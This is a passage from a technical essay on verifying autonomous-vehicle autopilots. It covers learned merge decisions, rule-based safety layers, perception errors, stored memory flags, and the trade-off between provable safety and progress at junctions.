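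A network like this could decide when to merge. If the autopilot starts 20 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s, the network might calculate the smaller of *x*ₐ − 39.4 and *x*_f − 13.1, and go first if the result is not negative. If it goes first at distances of 42 m and 14 m, it would then also go first at 55 m and 14 m.

A monotone decision is not enough if the network still controls how hard the vehicle accelerates. The comfortable autopilot also decided to go first at 55 m, but accelerated too gently. Requiring it to accelerate at least as hard when the arriving vehicle is further away could instead make it accelerate too hard and hit the front vehicle.

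One solution is to let the network decide only whether to go, and to fix the acceleration for each position and speed of the ego vehicle. Suppose the car manages to go first in a hard case. In an easier case, it starts from the same state and the other vehicles are at least as far away, so the network again decides to go and the car moves the same way. This repeats in every cycle until the car has crossed. It reaches the conflict point at the same time and speed as before, with at least as much room to stop. Such an autopilot is rational by the narrower rule and, if the car responds immediately, determinate. This argument is not from Li and colleagues' papers, but it shows that a learned decision can satisfy both assumptions.

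The network could still be wrong. If training set the limit for the arriving vehicle at 30 m instead of 39.4 m, the car would merge too early, but it would do so consistently, so a few boundary tests would reveal the fault.

The construction needs distances as inputs, but an end-to-end system receives images. When a car moves further away, some pixels get brighter and others darker, so no pixel has a value that always rises with distance. A separate perception stage has to estimate the distance first, which makes the system modular. Li and colleagues' doubt therefore seems justified for networks that drive directly from images, but not for every learned planner. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a gradual move from end-to-end designs towards modular ones, partly to make systems easier to understand.

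### Overriding a learned planner

Another option is to leave the planner unconstrained and check its output. A rule-based safety layer receives each proposed action, passes it on if it satisfies a rule, and otherwise replaces it. If the planner proposes accelerating from 10 m/s with 30 m of free space, a layer using Bozga and Sifakis's rule would reject the action, because accelerating requires 34.2 m, and could hold the speed instead. As long as the layer has correct values for the free space and the car's braking ability, the car always has room to stop, whatever the planner proposes.

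The layer does not make the planner rational or determinate. When the planner's choices satisfy the rule, any inconsistency in them still affects the drive. A planner that waits unnecessarily never triggers the layer.

A safety layer does not by itself guarantee that an autopilot behaves rationally. Li and colleagues found irrational safety failures in InterFuser despite its safety module. They did not compare it with a version without the module, so the module may have prevented other failures. The module relies on the network's estimate of where other vehicles are, so it can't correct for a vehicle the network has missed.

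### When the car misjudges its surroundings

All these designs depend on accurate perception, which Crisafulli and colleagues, like Bozga and Sifakis, take for granted.

Small errors can cause a crash. If a car at 10 m/s estimates that it has 35 m of free space but has only 30 m, the speed rule lets it accelerate. A second later, it is doing 12.5 m/s with 18.8 m left and needs 23 m to stop. If the engineer knows the error is never more than 5 m, subtracting 5 m from every estimate solves the problem. But a margin doesn't help if the car doesn't detect the obstacle at all.

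Perception errors can also break the rationality assumption. A car might correctly place one arriving vehicle at 42 m but judge another, partly hidden at 55 m, to be only 38 m away. Even with a monotone network, it can then go first in the harder case, at 42 m, and wait in the easier one, at 55 m. The car as a whole is inconsistent in the real distances, even though its network is consistent in the distances it receives.

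Even modular autopilots usually rely on neural networks for perception. Li and colleagues' target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour applies to the whole vehicle, and Sifakis thinks AI components can't currently reach that level. A proof about the planner can remove one source of failure but can't make the car more reliable than its perception.

### Why an autopilot may need a memory

Storing recent detections is one way to improve perception. Suppose a detector runs five times a second and misses a visible vehicle in 2 per cent of cycles, independently each time. A car without memory would lose track of that vehicle about once every ten seconds. If the car dropped the vehicle only after three misses in a row, it would lose track about once every seven hours. The benefit is much smaller if the misses have a common cause, such as fog.

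Memory also helps with vehicles that are temporarily hidden. Suppose a bus blocks the view of an arriving vehicle that was 60 m away a second ago. On a road with a limit of 15 m/s, that vehicle is still at least 45 m away, so the ego vehicle in the example, which needs 39.4 m by the 2025 formula, could go first. Without memory, the ego vehicle would have to assume a vehicle at the edge of its view, perhaps only 20 m away, and wait, which is also safe but slower.

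A third use is to stop the car from wavering. Suppose the arriving vehicle starts 40 m away and takes 2.67 seconds to reach the conflict point. The ego vehicle takes 2.62 seconds if it accelerates throughout. If a faulty measurement makes it brake at 4 m/s² for 0.2 seconds after the first second, it takes 2.82 seconds and the cars collide.

Bozga and Sifakis's 2024 design therefore stores a flag, which is off while the car is cautious and switches on when the clearance condition is met. The car then stays committed to crossing. But its behaviour now depends on the flag as well as on its position and speed. In the example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 9.2 m/s five metres before the conflict point and needs 10.6 m to stop. If a tester restarted it there with the flag off, it would have to be cautious even though it could no longer stop in time.

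Their rule for junctions where every road has a stop sign uses memory too. Each car records when it stopped, and the one that has waited longest goes first. A restarted car would record a new time and let the others go ahead of it.

As with deceleration, the tester can make the behaviour determinate again by including the stored information in the test's starting state. A flag at most doubles the number of states, so memory is manageable if the designer keeps it small and lets the tester read and set it. Sifakis's own 2026 proposal would make this harder, because it builds an autonomous system around a long-term memory that changes as the system learns. A car built that way might handle the same junction differently after a month of driving.

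### Consistent but useless

A controller that never moves the vehicle meets almost every requirement in this section. It is determinate, it keeps the vehicle in its free space, a safety layer never has to override it and, like the autopilot that always yields, it can't break the rationality rule. Sifakis distinguishes goals a system must maintain at all times, such as avoiding collisions, from goals it must reach, such as a destination, and points out that meeting the first kind does not ensure progress.

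Bozga and Sifakis add separate contracts for this in their 2022 paper. A car must move if its free space is at least a certain minimum, which is about 2.2 m with the values used earlier. If all cars have stopped, the central program must give at least one of them that much free space. This ensures that some car is always moving, but one car could still wait on a side road forever while the others drive past. Additional rules about whose turn it is are needed to prevent that.

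Making an autopilot provably safe can also slow its progress. In the merging example, the 2024 clearance condition requires the arriving vehicle to be 4.5 seconds away at the speed limit, while the 2025 formula requires 2.6 seconds. If cars passed at random on the main road, four seconds apart on average, about 52 per cent of the gaps would be longer than 2.6 seconds, but only 32 per cent longer than 4.5 seconds.

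The clearance condition at least specifies when the car should go, so a tester can include cases that clearly meet it and fail a car that is still waiting when the test ends.
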